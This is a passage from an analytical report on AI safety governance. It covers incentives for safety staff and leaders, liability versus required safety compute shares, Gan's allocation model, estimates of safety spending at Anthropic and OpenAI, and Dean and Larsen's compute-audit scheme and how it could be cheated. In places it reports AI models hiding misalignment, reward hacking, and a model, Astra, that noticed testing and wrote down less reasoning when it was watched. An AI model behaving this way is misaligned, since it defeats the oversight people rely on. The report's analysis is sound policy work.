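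|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Leaders | 40% | 48% | 35.4 | 45% |
| 40% | Staff | 12% | 76% | 31.9 | 77% |
| 50% | Leaders | 38% | 50% | 39.1 | 50% |
| 50% | Staff | 13% | 75% | 39.1 | 77% |
| 60% | Leaders | 34% | 53% | 43.3 | 55% |
| 60% | Staff | 13% | 74% | 45.9 | 76% |

At 50% agreement, leaders do equally well whether or not they let staff decide. Above that, they do better by letting staff decide, even though staff will sometimes choose a safeguard that leaders would have rejected.

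These calculations don't include the public's interests. Suppose the staff's preferred safeguard is also the best one for the public. At 40% agreement, leaders would keep the decision, and the company would adopt that safeguard 45% of the time, compared with 77% if staff decided. But if the leaders' choice is better for the public, perhaps because staff favour safeguards that make interesting research, the company would adopt it 52% of the time if leaders decided and 33% if staff did. Staff know more in both cases, but whether the public gains from their knowledge depends on whether staff's or leaders' preferences are closer to its own. Aghion and Tirole take those preferences as given.

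The example also shows when staff would share what they know. If leaders have formal authority, staff want them to be well informed only when the chance of agreement is higher than the staff's own chance of finding the answer. This is true at 60% agreement (60% against 53%), so staff would share information that made the leaders' investigation easier. It is not true at 40% (40% against 48%), so staff would do better to withhold that information. Centralising decisions may therefore leave a company's leaders less well informed if they and the safety staff often disagree.

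Aghion and Tirole also discuss an intermediate arrangement, in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can reverse the action later. Because reversing it causes some loss, the principal intervenes only when a lot is at stake. This resembles letting staff halt a training run while someone else decides whether to restart it, and it gives staff a reason to investigate without giving them the final decision.

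The theory can also describe a government supervising a developer. Overloaded principals learn less about each decision and approve more of their agents' proposals. They also investigate less when a product will soon be obsolete, because each week of delay takes up a larger share of its useful life. Frontier models are replaced within months and the American testing centre is short of staff, so a federal regulator with full formal authority might still approve most of what developers propose.

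AI development breaks at least two of the formal model's assumptions. In the model, anyone who investigates successfully learns everything, but a safety team can test an AI system for months and still not know whether it hides its abilities. Doing nothing is also harmless in the model, so an uninformed decision-maker can always wait. But a developer that fails to choose a safeguard may release the system without one.

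### What happens when a company can measure only capability

Leaders can also change what staff do through pay and promotion, without giving orders. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines workers who have several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. Its main example is schoolteachers, who may drill pupils for tests and neglect curiosity and clear writing if their pay depends on test scores. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the test answers to improve her own performance rating.

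AI developers can easily measure benchmark scores, revenue and launch dates, but they have a much harder time measuring whether a safeguard would stop a deceptive model, and a safeguard that works results in no visible incident.

Suppose a researcher is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and to split the time as the manager asks, say 25 hours on capability and 15 on safety. The company then offers a bonus for benchmark gains. Every hour of safety work now costs the researcher money, so all 40 hours go to capability, perhaps with a few extra. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured work is vital, the best contract in such a case is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind an uncertain income.

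The effect is weaker if the two kinds of work compete less directly. The best reward for an extra hour of capability work is then

**reward = (*V*c − *k* × *V*s) / (1 + *r* × σ² × *m*)**

where *V*c and *V*s are the values of an extra hour on capability and on safety, and *k* is the number of safety hours lost for each extra hour on capability. In the denominator, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the error in measuring capability, and *m* is larger when workers respond less to rewards.

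If a company can measure capability perfectly, the denominator is 1. For example, if an hour of capability work is worth $100, an hour of safety work is worth $150, and each extra hour of capability work displaces half an hour of safety work, the best reward is $100 − 0.5 × $150 = $25. If safety work were worth $200 an hour, the best reward would be zero. But sometimes the two kinds of work help each other, as when reducing reward hacking also makes a model more useful. *k* is then negative, and the company can reward capability more strongly without reducing effort on safety.

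Leaders face the same distortion. Investors see revenue and the share price every day, but they can't see a small change in the chance of catastrophe. A chief executive with a large shareholding therefore has a strong incentive to focus on the measured task, even if the company's stated mission gives safety equal weight. Staff who hold shares have the same incentive, but it is weaker because one researcher's work barely moves the price.

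The first of Holmstrom and Milgrom's two remedies is to put duties that are easy to measure into one job with strong rewards, and duties that are hard to measure into another with weak ones. A developer could pay capability researchers for results and safety researchers a fixed salary that doesn't depend on launches. That wouldn't help much if the people who allocate compute to both teams were still paid for launches. Separating the jobs is also hard when the same training run determines how capable and how safe a model is.

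The other remedy is to restrict competing activities. An employer who can't measure the work it wants can forbid some of the alternatives, which is how Holmstrom and Milgrom explain many rigid bureaucratic rules. Amodei's proposed wait before a new model is allowed to help build its successors follows a similar logic. A government can't easily reward safety research it can't measure, but it can temporarily remove one of the most attractive other uses for the same staff and compute.

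All of this assumes that the employer values the unmeasured work. Leaders who care little about safety would choose the strong capability bonus on purpose. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining how a well-meaning developer could neglect safety than for correcting a careless one.

### Liability or a required safety share

A government has to influence developers without knowing exactly what safety work costs them. It can put a price on harm, for instance by making developers pay for damage, or it can require a fixed quantity of safety effort. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out when each is better. He assumed that the regulator must choose a single price or quantity and keep it for a while, and that the company learns its true costs after the choice. The advantage of a price over a quantity is roughly

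**Δ = σ² × (C″ + B″) / (2 × C″²)**

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of an extra unit of effort, C″ is how fast that cost rises as effort grows, and B″ is how fast the benefit of an extra unit changes. B″ is negative because each unit helps less than the one before. A price is better when Δ is positive, which means the cost of an extra unit rises faster than its benefit falls.

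Suppose a regulator wants a developer to spend 10% of its research compute on safety. At that level, the regulator expects one more percentage point to cost $20 million, but it will actually cost either $26 million or $14 million. Each further point costs $2 million more than the last. If the regulator requires a 10% share, the developer spends 10% whatever the cost. If the regulator instead pays $20 million per point, or charges that much for each missing point, the developer will choose 7% when costs are high and 13% when they are low.

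If the benefit of an extra point falls by only $1 million with each point, this flexibility is useful and the price is better than the required share by $4.5 million. If it falls by $5 million with each point, because safeguards fail badly below about 10% and improve little above it, the required share is better by $13.5 million.

Liability works like a price, because each extra point of safety reduces what the developer expects to pay in damages. In principle, it could work better than both of Weitzman's instruments. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would take the whole benefit curve into account, and could choose the right amount of safety given its actual costs. But bankruptcy limits what a developer can pay. If it could cover only a quarter of the damage, the price in the example would fall to $5 million, and the developer would choose 2.5% instead of 10%. After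 a large enough catastrophe, there might also be no court to award damages.

Liability may also fail to increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a provider that supplies an AI model to companies that build products on it. It finds that making the provider liable encourages safety investment directly but discourages it indirectly, because lower profits leave everyone with less to invest. In one case, the provider charges its customers more, and nobody's investment or profit changes.

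Uncertainty about benefits doesn't appear in Weitzman's formula because it makes both instruments worse by the same amount. Not knowing how dangerous AI is would therefore give no reason to prefer liability to a required share, or the reverse. But this result assumes that costs and benefits are unrelated. If models turn out to be badly misaligned, safety work may become both more expensive and more valuable. A developer facing a fixed price would then do less of it just when the public needed it most, which favours a required quantity.

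When there are many companies and their costs vary independently, a price has the advantage of shifting safety work to those that can do it cheaply. This advantage is smaller in frontier AI, which has few developers using similar methods. It might disappear if one careless company could cause a catastrophe, because extra safety work at a rival wouldn't make up for that company's carelessness.

Time matters in a similar way. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) explains why many economists favour a price on carbon dioxide. The damage comes from a stock built up over a long time. Five or ten years of emissions change that stock only slightly, so the benefit of cutting another tonne stays almost constant. Safety knowledge also accumulates, but if AI advances from automating coding to surpassing experts in 18 months, one year's work could be most of the safety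 work ever done, and falling short could be much more harmful.

These considerations mostly favour a required share for catastrophic harm, while liability suits smaller harms that a company can pay for. A government could also use both, making a developer liable for harm and requiring it to meet a minimum share. Weitzman notes that a price combined with a floor and a ceiling on quantity must do at least as well as either instrument alone, since it includes both as special cases.

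Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that governments whose pollution affects one another should each still follow the original rule when they regulate separately, provided that their uncertainties are independent. That condition probably doesn't hold for the United States and China, because an alignment method that fails in one country is unlikely to work in the other.

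### Gan's model of who gives up compute for safety

Setting a minimum share does not specify where the extra compute should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, compares two sources. Gan's hypothetical developer starts with 50% of its total compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The total doubles every six months. Without intervention, the developer's AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts, which Gan calls the takeoff period.

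The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. In each month, the risk of this is

**risk = (risk from operating at the current level + risk from each advance × pace) × e^(−*S*)**

where *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. Slowing down doesn't change the risk that comes with each advance, but it exposes people to each level for longer. It also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the next level arrives. If *H* is the total of the monthly risks, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

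A regulator divides the compute to make that probability as low as possible within two limits. Customers may lose no more than a set amount of service, which in the main case is 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. No capability milestone may slip by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the developer. The regulator therefore decides how much sacrifice is acceptable and how to divide the resources, while the developer carries out the research.

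If the extra safety compute comes from customers, each new capability still arrives on its original date. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, but halving the research share delays the end of the takeoff period by only 4.1 months, partly because compute keeps growing. At the allocation Gan uses for comparison, moving a unit of compute from research to safety cuts total risk by 25% more than moving one from customers. But taking compute from research also postpones the better service that customers would get from the finished AI.

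The table shows how much each source cuts *H* for each unit of service that customers lose. Which source cuts *H* more per unit depends on what happens to research compute once the developer no longer needs it for capability research.

| After the takeoff period | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freed compute serves customers, who get 95% of the total | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
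| Freed compute can't serve customers, who stay at 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Taking compute from customers and delaying break even at a customer share of 63.5% after the takeoff period. Above that share, taking compute sacrifices less, because delay would keep a large improvement from customers.

Other changes can reverse the answer. Each further cut in service hurts customers more than the last, so once the permitted loss of service exceeds about 30%, taking compute from capability research does less harm. The same is true if research starts with more than 64% of compute, because losing one percentage point then delays it less. One developer's 2026 accounts suggest that its research share is above 64%. The answer depends just as much on how quickly extra service loses value to customers, which Gan assumes instead of measuring.

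Without intervention, the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project. Raising safety's share to a constant 14.8% of total compute, by taking compute away from serving customers, reduces the probability to about 58%. Doing much of the safety work early reduces it to 51% for the same loss of service. In that case, safety's share starts at more than a third of all compute and falls to 5% by halfway through the rise in capability. Early work protects against all the later risk, and customers lose less because there is less compute to give up and the AI is not yet as useful. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point.

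If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. Both results come from cutting *H* by about 49%, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, so the second result isn't separate evidence that the policy works. The percentages differ only because the starting points do. If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, the probability would fall less from either starting point.

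Gan tested whether a regulator would do badly by fixing the division of compute before staff can say which safety methods work. The test used 13 different assumptions about how productive safety research is, whether its lessons carry over to stronger models, and whether it also advances capability. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't advance capability, the fixed division came within 0.15 percentage points of the best fixed division an informed regulator could have chosen from the same options.

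A government may therefore be able to set a safety share without knowing which safety methods will work, which weakens the case for leaving the budget to the best-informed people. The exception is safety work that also improves capability. It causes less delay and costs customers less, so an informed regulator would have ordered more of it, and a share set without this knowledge could be 5.9 points worse than the informed choice. Learning whether the two kinds of work overlap would remove that gap, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. Technical staff are most likely to know how large the overlap is, so their advice would still be important to the regulator.

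A fixed rule can perform nearly as well as the alternatives and still leave the public in great danger. If the danger continues after the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe under that rule is 99%.

Gan's exercise differs most from real AI development in its incentives. Its developer has no aims of its own and follows the prescribed allocation exactly, whereas a real developer has reasons to call capability work safety research. The developer's rival appears only as a 12-month deadline. The regulator cares only about catastrophe and customer service, unlike a government that wants to beat China. The results are therefore more useful for deciding what a trustworthy regulator should order than for deciding who can be trusted to regulate.

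### Whether one actor's safety work displaces another's

In Gan's model, a regulator can get more safety work done by ordering it. This is harder when several independent actors contribute, according to an argument made in 2026. A developer has commercial reasons to do some safety work, because accidents bring lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. It will keep spending until another dollar on safety earns no more than another dollar on capability. If a charity or government then pays for the same kind of work, the developer can do less of it and put the savings into capability.

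Suppose a developer finds it worthwhile to have 100 units of safety work done. If outsiders do 20 of them and publish the results, the developer does only the other 80, and the total stays at 100. The total rises only if outsiders do more than 100 units.

This depends on the outside work being a close substitute for the developer's own. Research that makes safeguards cheaper can have the opposite effect, because the developer may install some that it would otherwise have skipped. Buck Shlegeris expects outsiders to provide this kind of research to the ten employees in his scenario of a careless company. Displacement should also be weak where a company has little commercial reason to do the work itself, as with research on verifying an international treaty.

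Outside checks don't necessarily replace a company's own work. While preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a break-in they had missed, which led them to do a much larger search. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators after Amodei had done so, which suggests that one developer's commitment can also encourage another's. With only two cases, both involving companies under unusual public scrutiny at the time, we can't tell how often outside checks displace internal work.

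A legal minimum can limit displacement if it is high enough. A developer that would spend 6% of its research compute on safety must add four percentage points to meet a 10% requirement, however much outsiders do. A 5% requirement would not change its spending, and a weak rule might even do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models minimum safety standards when a general developer moves first and a specialist then adapts its technology. If the standard binds only the specialist, the general developer might do less safety work and leave the specialist to make up the difference.

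The second part of the 2026 argument concerns warning signs. Visible accidents worry companies, governments and the public, who then do more about safety. As accidents become rarer, worry fades and effort falls again. On this view, work that prevents small accidents may achieve little in the long run, and could even do harm if a larger accident would have led to a treaty. One suggestion that follows is to delay some safeguards against misbehaving AI until models are nearly able to take over.

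The Hugging Face hack fits the first half of this cycle, because OpenAI paused training and tightened its security afterwards. But the cycle depends on reliable warning signs, and a model that hides its misalignment produces none, so safety effort could settle at a level that seems adequate but is too low. Nobody knows exactly when models will be able to take over, so a developer that waited for the right moment to install safeguards could easily miss it.

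Delay also raises risk in Gan's calculations, where doing safety work early instead of spreading it evenly over time lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 6.7 percentage points. Those calculations leave out the political effect of accidents, so a frightening accident might still do more good than the early work. But someone would have to be confident that an accident would have that effect before leaving people exposed to one that a known safeguard could prevent. Publishing the near misses that safeguards catch would give governments some of the same warning with much less harm.

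## How much effort safety receives, and whether a required share could be checked

A government that wants to set a useful minimum for safety spending has to know what developers spend now, but developers have published very little about it.

### Anthropic's figure of 6%

The most detailed disclosure is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026. It covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That would make compute a useful point of control for anyone trying to slow development.

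From 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* That total excludes the chips that serve customers. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic considered the estimate conservative, because it classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

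Journalists disagree about a second figure, 12%. Mint, The Business Times and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* present it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carries out. Ghaffary gives a range of 6 to 12% of computing resources for "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes 12% to be the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of every kind, which would not measure safety effort. Four of the five accounts treat 12% as a safety figure, so it probably is one, but the 6% figure is more certain.

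If the likelier meaning is right, less than 6% of the compute for research led by people went to safety. For example, if AI-driven research used a quarter of all research compute, its safety work would account for 3 of the 6 percentage points. The other 3 points would come from the remaining three-quarters of the compute, so the safety share of research led by people would be 4%.

The snapshot covers one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. Business Today reports the company's warning that compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down, and wants its embedded evaluators to monitor those numbers.

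Even a small share is a lot of money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research, which is only a guess, 6% of that research spending would be about $300 million for the quarter. At the growth rate in the paper's title, a constant share would mean four times as much safety spending a year later.

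Whether that growth is reassuring depends on whether the amount of safety work grows with capability. If making a model safe takes a roughly fixed amount of work, a constant share of a growing budget will eventually pay for it. But if every advance in capability creates proportionally more safety work, a developer could quadruple its spending each year and be no closer to finishing.

### Counts of people and papers

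Other estimates count staff instead of measuring compute. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March that the people at AI companies who concentrate on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner on that route seats roughly 300 people. Olson compared the investment in safety jobs to a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems.

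A headcount depends heavily on job titles. An engineer who spends half the week securing model weights might count as one safety employee, half of one, or none. A new graduate also counts the same as the head of a research team, who may control thousands of chips.

Publications are easier to count because anyone can see them. One analyst collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, covering different periods up to 2025. The analyst used a Google model to estimate from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share of publications was falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind, although the margins of error overlapped or nearly did.

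Anthropic's decline may be an artefact of the count, which missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, including work on models that fake good behaviour. DeepMind's share probably looks too low because its index includes much scientific work unrelated to its main AI models. But all three companies keep most of their best capability research secret while publishing safety research fairly freely, which makes safety look like a larger part of their work than it is.

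Combining these figures would not give a sensible ranking of developers, because they measure different things. OpenAI's monitoring, which is one safeguard, uses roughly 20% as much inference compute as the activity it monitors, whereas Anthropic's 6% is safety's share of research. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic. Safety work also differs in the resources it needs. A team that reads model transcripts by hand needs many people and few chips, while an automated monitor needs the opposite.

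Even a company's total compute is open to dispute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that a developer may earn money from this capacity without being able to switch it to research. Developers also account for it differently. Anthropic pays for the hosted capacity and books all the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, booked 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the chips. If a developer has 100 units of its own compute, uses 4 of them for safety, and has another 25 at cloud partners, its safety share is 4% without the partners' chips and 3.2% with them.

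### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI's best-known commitment on safety resources had this kind of problem. In July 2023, the company set up a team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

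Many people took this to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, and people at the company understood it as a promise to the new team. The wording guaranteed less. The words "to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, however much the company grew, and the four-year period allowed OpenAI to put off using most of the compute until 2027. OpenAI also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so Superalignment had no clear claim to the whole amount.

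People familiar with the team's work told Fortune in May 2024 that it had never come close to getting a fifth, and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved Superalignment less than a year after announcing it.

Later in 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that it had committed at least 20% of the resources it had secured to AI safety over several years, and had always meant this to cover safety efforts across the company. This purpose was also broader than the one announced in 2023, which was aligning superintelligence. "AI safety" could include routine tests and filters for products that OpenAI was going to release anyway.

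OpenAI could still keep the promise in this form by July 2027, but it would be a small commitment by then. By You's estimate, OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled each year. If its compute grew as fast, the total in July 2026 would be 27 times that of July 2023, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 0.7% of the 2026 total. The true figure may be higher, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI didn't reveal in 2023 how much compute it had secured, so outsiders couldn't calculate how much it had promised.

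The episode is evidence against relying on leadership's promises, at least vague ones. The team could end up short of compute without anyone breaking the promise's literal terms. A law could avoid the same dispute by specifying who gets the compute, by what date, and what total the share is measured against.

### The proposal to spend a third of research budgets

In May 2024, the same month that OpenAI dissolved the team, 25 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton published a more ambitious proposal in *Science*. They wanted large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

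A third of a research budget isn't the same as a third of research compute, because the budget also pays for staff. The third also covers ethical use, which a developer might not class as safety. The researchers based the fraction on their sense of how much the balance had to change, not on a calculation of risk. The recommended starting share in Gan's model is similar, but it is a share of all compute, including compute used to serve customers.

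The cost in slower progress might be smaller than the fraction suggests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Ryan Greenblatt's for software progress, meaning better algorithms and training methods as opposed to more chips:

**rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research from 6% to a third, capability research would keep about 71% of its former resources. Software progress would slow by about 14% if only the compute moved, and by 29% if the same proportion of researchers moved too. The slowdown would be larger in the second case because researchers and chips each do less without the other.

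Those results assume that the work moved to safety contributes nothing to capability. In practice some of it would, so the slowdown would be smaller.

### What Anthropic changed in the autumn of 2026

In the months after its July snapshot, Anthropic reassigned staff as well as changing its compute-heavy plans. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. On 30 November, Amodei announced that more than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders.

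If Olson's estimate was about right, the larger group alone equals about a third of everyone working mainly on AI safety in March. The comparison may slightly overstate Anthropic's safety effort, since its total includes security engineers, whom Olson may not have counted. But most of the dozens who moved earlier came from teams that build models, so their transfers took effort away from capability research as well as adding to safety. Some of them will need time to learn the new work.

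Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by six weeks, from November to January, to protect model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. Before training with a major new algorithm, it now assesses whether the algorithm would make models harder to monitor.

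Anthropic's 14-day wait for new models also takes calendar time. Amodei wrote that holding models back had caused "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Delaying a large training run does not necessarily reduce capability research. The company can use the same chips for smaller experiments in the meantime, and may start the run in January with better methods than it had in November. The staff transfers are harder to undo quietly, because the transferred staff would notice. Neither change shows whether safety's share of research compute has risen above 6%.

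These steps support the case for letting company leaders decide, since Anthropic took them without any legal requirement and at some expense. They also suggest that its leaders no longer considered the July level of effort adequate for the next model. The danger may have grown and required more effort, or the July level may have been too low all along. In the second case, nobody outside the company had the power to raise it.

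### How Dean and Larsen would track compute

Checking a required share would need better evidence than a company's own sample week. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes a method mainly meant to slow capability research by moving compute to other uses. The method's records could also show how much a developer spends on safety. Dean and Larsen both helped write *AI 2027*.

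The method has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. A research entry also identifies the owner, the code and the data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the work started. An entry for customer use identifies the account and the model, and records whether the results feed back into training.
2. The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of Nvidia's H100. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and the company estimates how much compute stood idle.
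3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, chip-conversion rates and estimated error. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as non-capability work.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also helps safety. This makes it harder for a developer to relabel its research, but it could discourage some useful work. Efforts to reduce reward hacking, for instance, would probably count as capability work and compete with everything else under the limit. Dean and Larsen accept that edge cases are unavoidable, and care mainly that nobody can use supposedly harmless compute to make large capability gains.

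In one example of a company under no limit, capability research takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%. Another 2% serves customers but also produces data that the company then trains on, and counting this as capability work brings that category to 66%. Safeguard classifiers, which watch for misuse, take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. After the company slows down, capability work takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

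The unrestricted example shows how much a company could raise its apparent safety share by choosing the definition. The table counts all non-capability research as safety research, which is a generous assumption.

| What counts as safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capability research | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capability research | All research compute | 5.9% |
| Non-capability research and safeguard classifiers | All compute | 8% |
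| Non-capability research and safeguard classifiers | All research and safeguard compute | 11.1% |

The 5.9% is close to Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of the same total. A company could also truthfully report 11.1% for the same chips. If a law required "10% for safety" without defining the terms, that company could comply without changing anything.

### How a company could cheat

Dean and Larsen identify seven attacks on their system and concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They worry most about two attacks that don't require a company to lie outright. A company could do capability work on compute outside the system, for example by paying another firm to run experiments or generate training data. Or its reviewers could persuade themselves that doubtful projects don't count as capability work. Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they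 are doing neither.

The random sample helps detect misclassification. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be sampled, so a company can't easily hide one large project among many small ones. If 10% of the compute reported as non-capability were really used for capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If the share were only 2%, the chance would be about 45% for one report and 91% over four. Someone would still have to recognise from the description what the project was for.

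A company could also change its reported research share by changing how it converts between types of chip. Suppose it runs research on 100 new chips and serves customers on 100 old ones. If a new chip counts as three old ones, research takes 75% of the compute. If it counts as two, research takes 67%, with the same chips doing the same work. This is a good reason to publish the conversion rates.

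Customer traffic is harder to check. Some customers have agreements that forbid the developer from keeping their text, so the log would record the account and the amount of use but not the text. An auditor would have to find some other way to tell whether an account belonged to a real customer or to the developer's own researchers.

A company could also split a large job into many small ones. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for cloud providers to detect this tactic. Splitting helps most against rules that apply only to jobs above a certain size. It helps much less against a limit on a company's total hours, because the small jobs add up to the same number. But if a developer runs its own data centre instead of renting chips, there is no separate provider to observe the jobs.

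Dean and Larsen also consider the possibility that executives will lie or that employees will deceive executives. They propose putting the disclosures first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or another channel with serious penalties. A chief executive who might be liable for a false figure would have a strong reason to have it checked internally before publication.

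The logs could also help check Anthropic's 14-day wait. They record which model did each piece of internal work and which research jobs it launched, so an auditor could look for jobs that a model started less than 14 days after its training ended. Someone would have to define when training ended, since developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training run.

### What an error of 6% would allow

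Dean and Larsen argue that with stronger auditing, the error could be about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. This figure is an estimate, and nobody has yet tried the system on a developer with a reason to defeat it.

If the figure means 6 percentage points of a company's total compute, the method would work much better for some rules than for others. A company with a 20% limit on capability work might secretly use 26%. That is nearly a third more than the law allows, but still far below the unrestricted 66%, so the public would get most of the intended slowdown.

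With the same error, a small safety requirement would be almost impossible to enforce. A company that reported using 4% of its compute for safety research could be using none, and one that reported 10% could be using 4%. If the requirement were one-third, a company that reported meeting it would be using at least about 27%, which is still several times the share in the example. A government that wants to check compliance should therefore either limit capability work or set a large minimum for safety. Starting with a modest minimum and raising it later might be easier politically, but inspectors would struggle to tell whether companies had complied.

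A limit on capability work would slow the developer's progress, though by a smaller proportion than it cuts compute. Cutting capability compute from 66% to 20% of the total is a reduction of about 70%. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress would continue at 58% of its former rate if the amount of labour stayed the same. It might slow more, because AI agents now do much of the labour and they need compute too.

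Tadepalli argues that compute limits would be more effective than METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's research to AI. Tadepalli points out that when researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. After allowing for those chips, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If extra compute explains much of the acceleration, taking compute away should reverse much of it.

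The think tank IFP would wait before imposing such costs. It proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous. A developer that crossed a threshold would then have an incentive to move resources out of that research, for instance into serving customers and building new applications. Developers would avoid the cost if the danger never appeared, but the threshold has to come early enough for them to move chips and staff before the danger arrives.

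A required share might also have only a modest effect on the race with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Each step up in capability needs several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls back by less than a full step. China is also short of chips. The article concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead if compute were limited, but probably not all of it.

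### Whether a share of spending measures safety

All these figures measure the effort a company puts into safety work, but the public cares about the results. For example, OpenAI's pause before releasing Astra gave testers more time, which made the uncertainty about the model's safety clearer but did not remove it. The testers found that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that they told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

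A rising share can even be a sign of bad engineering. Suppose one company's monitor uses 8% of its compute and catches 80% of attacks, while a rival's uses 2% and catches 95%. A law that required 8% would force the rival to use more compute, and its easiest way to comply might be to run the same monitor several times.

Safety research may need people with good ideas more than it needs compute. If a company has few people with good ideas for testing deceptive models, hiring more such people will help more than tripling their chips, though good ideas are hard to produce by a deadline set by a legislature. Some critics reject spending compute on automated safety research altogether, arguing that any AI able to solve the alignment problem would already be too dangerous to use. But weaker models can still do useful safety work, such as finding security flaws and checking other models' transcripts,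 and AI already does both.

An alternative is to regulate the risk itself. The AI Futures Project has considered a system that would give companies a reason to choose safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient, because these would lower their assessed risk. A spending rule would give no credit for that choice, but an auditor could check compliance by counting chip-hours, without knowing how dangerous a model is. Regulating risk requires someone to assess it, and the group warns that such subjective judgements are more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

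The objection is strongest against a minimum share for safety, which is useful only if the extra work is good. A limit on capability research delays more dangerous models even if every safety project fails. In Dean and Larsen's example, the limit frees 46% of the company's compute, and about 70% of that goes to customers. The revenue would make the limit easier for the company to bear. If the remaining 14 percentage points all went to safety research, its share of total compute would grow from at most 4% to as much as 18%. But the limit alone would not require the company to use any of the freed compute for safety.

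## Whether internal safeguards hold under commercial pressure

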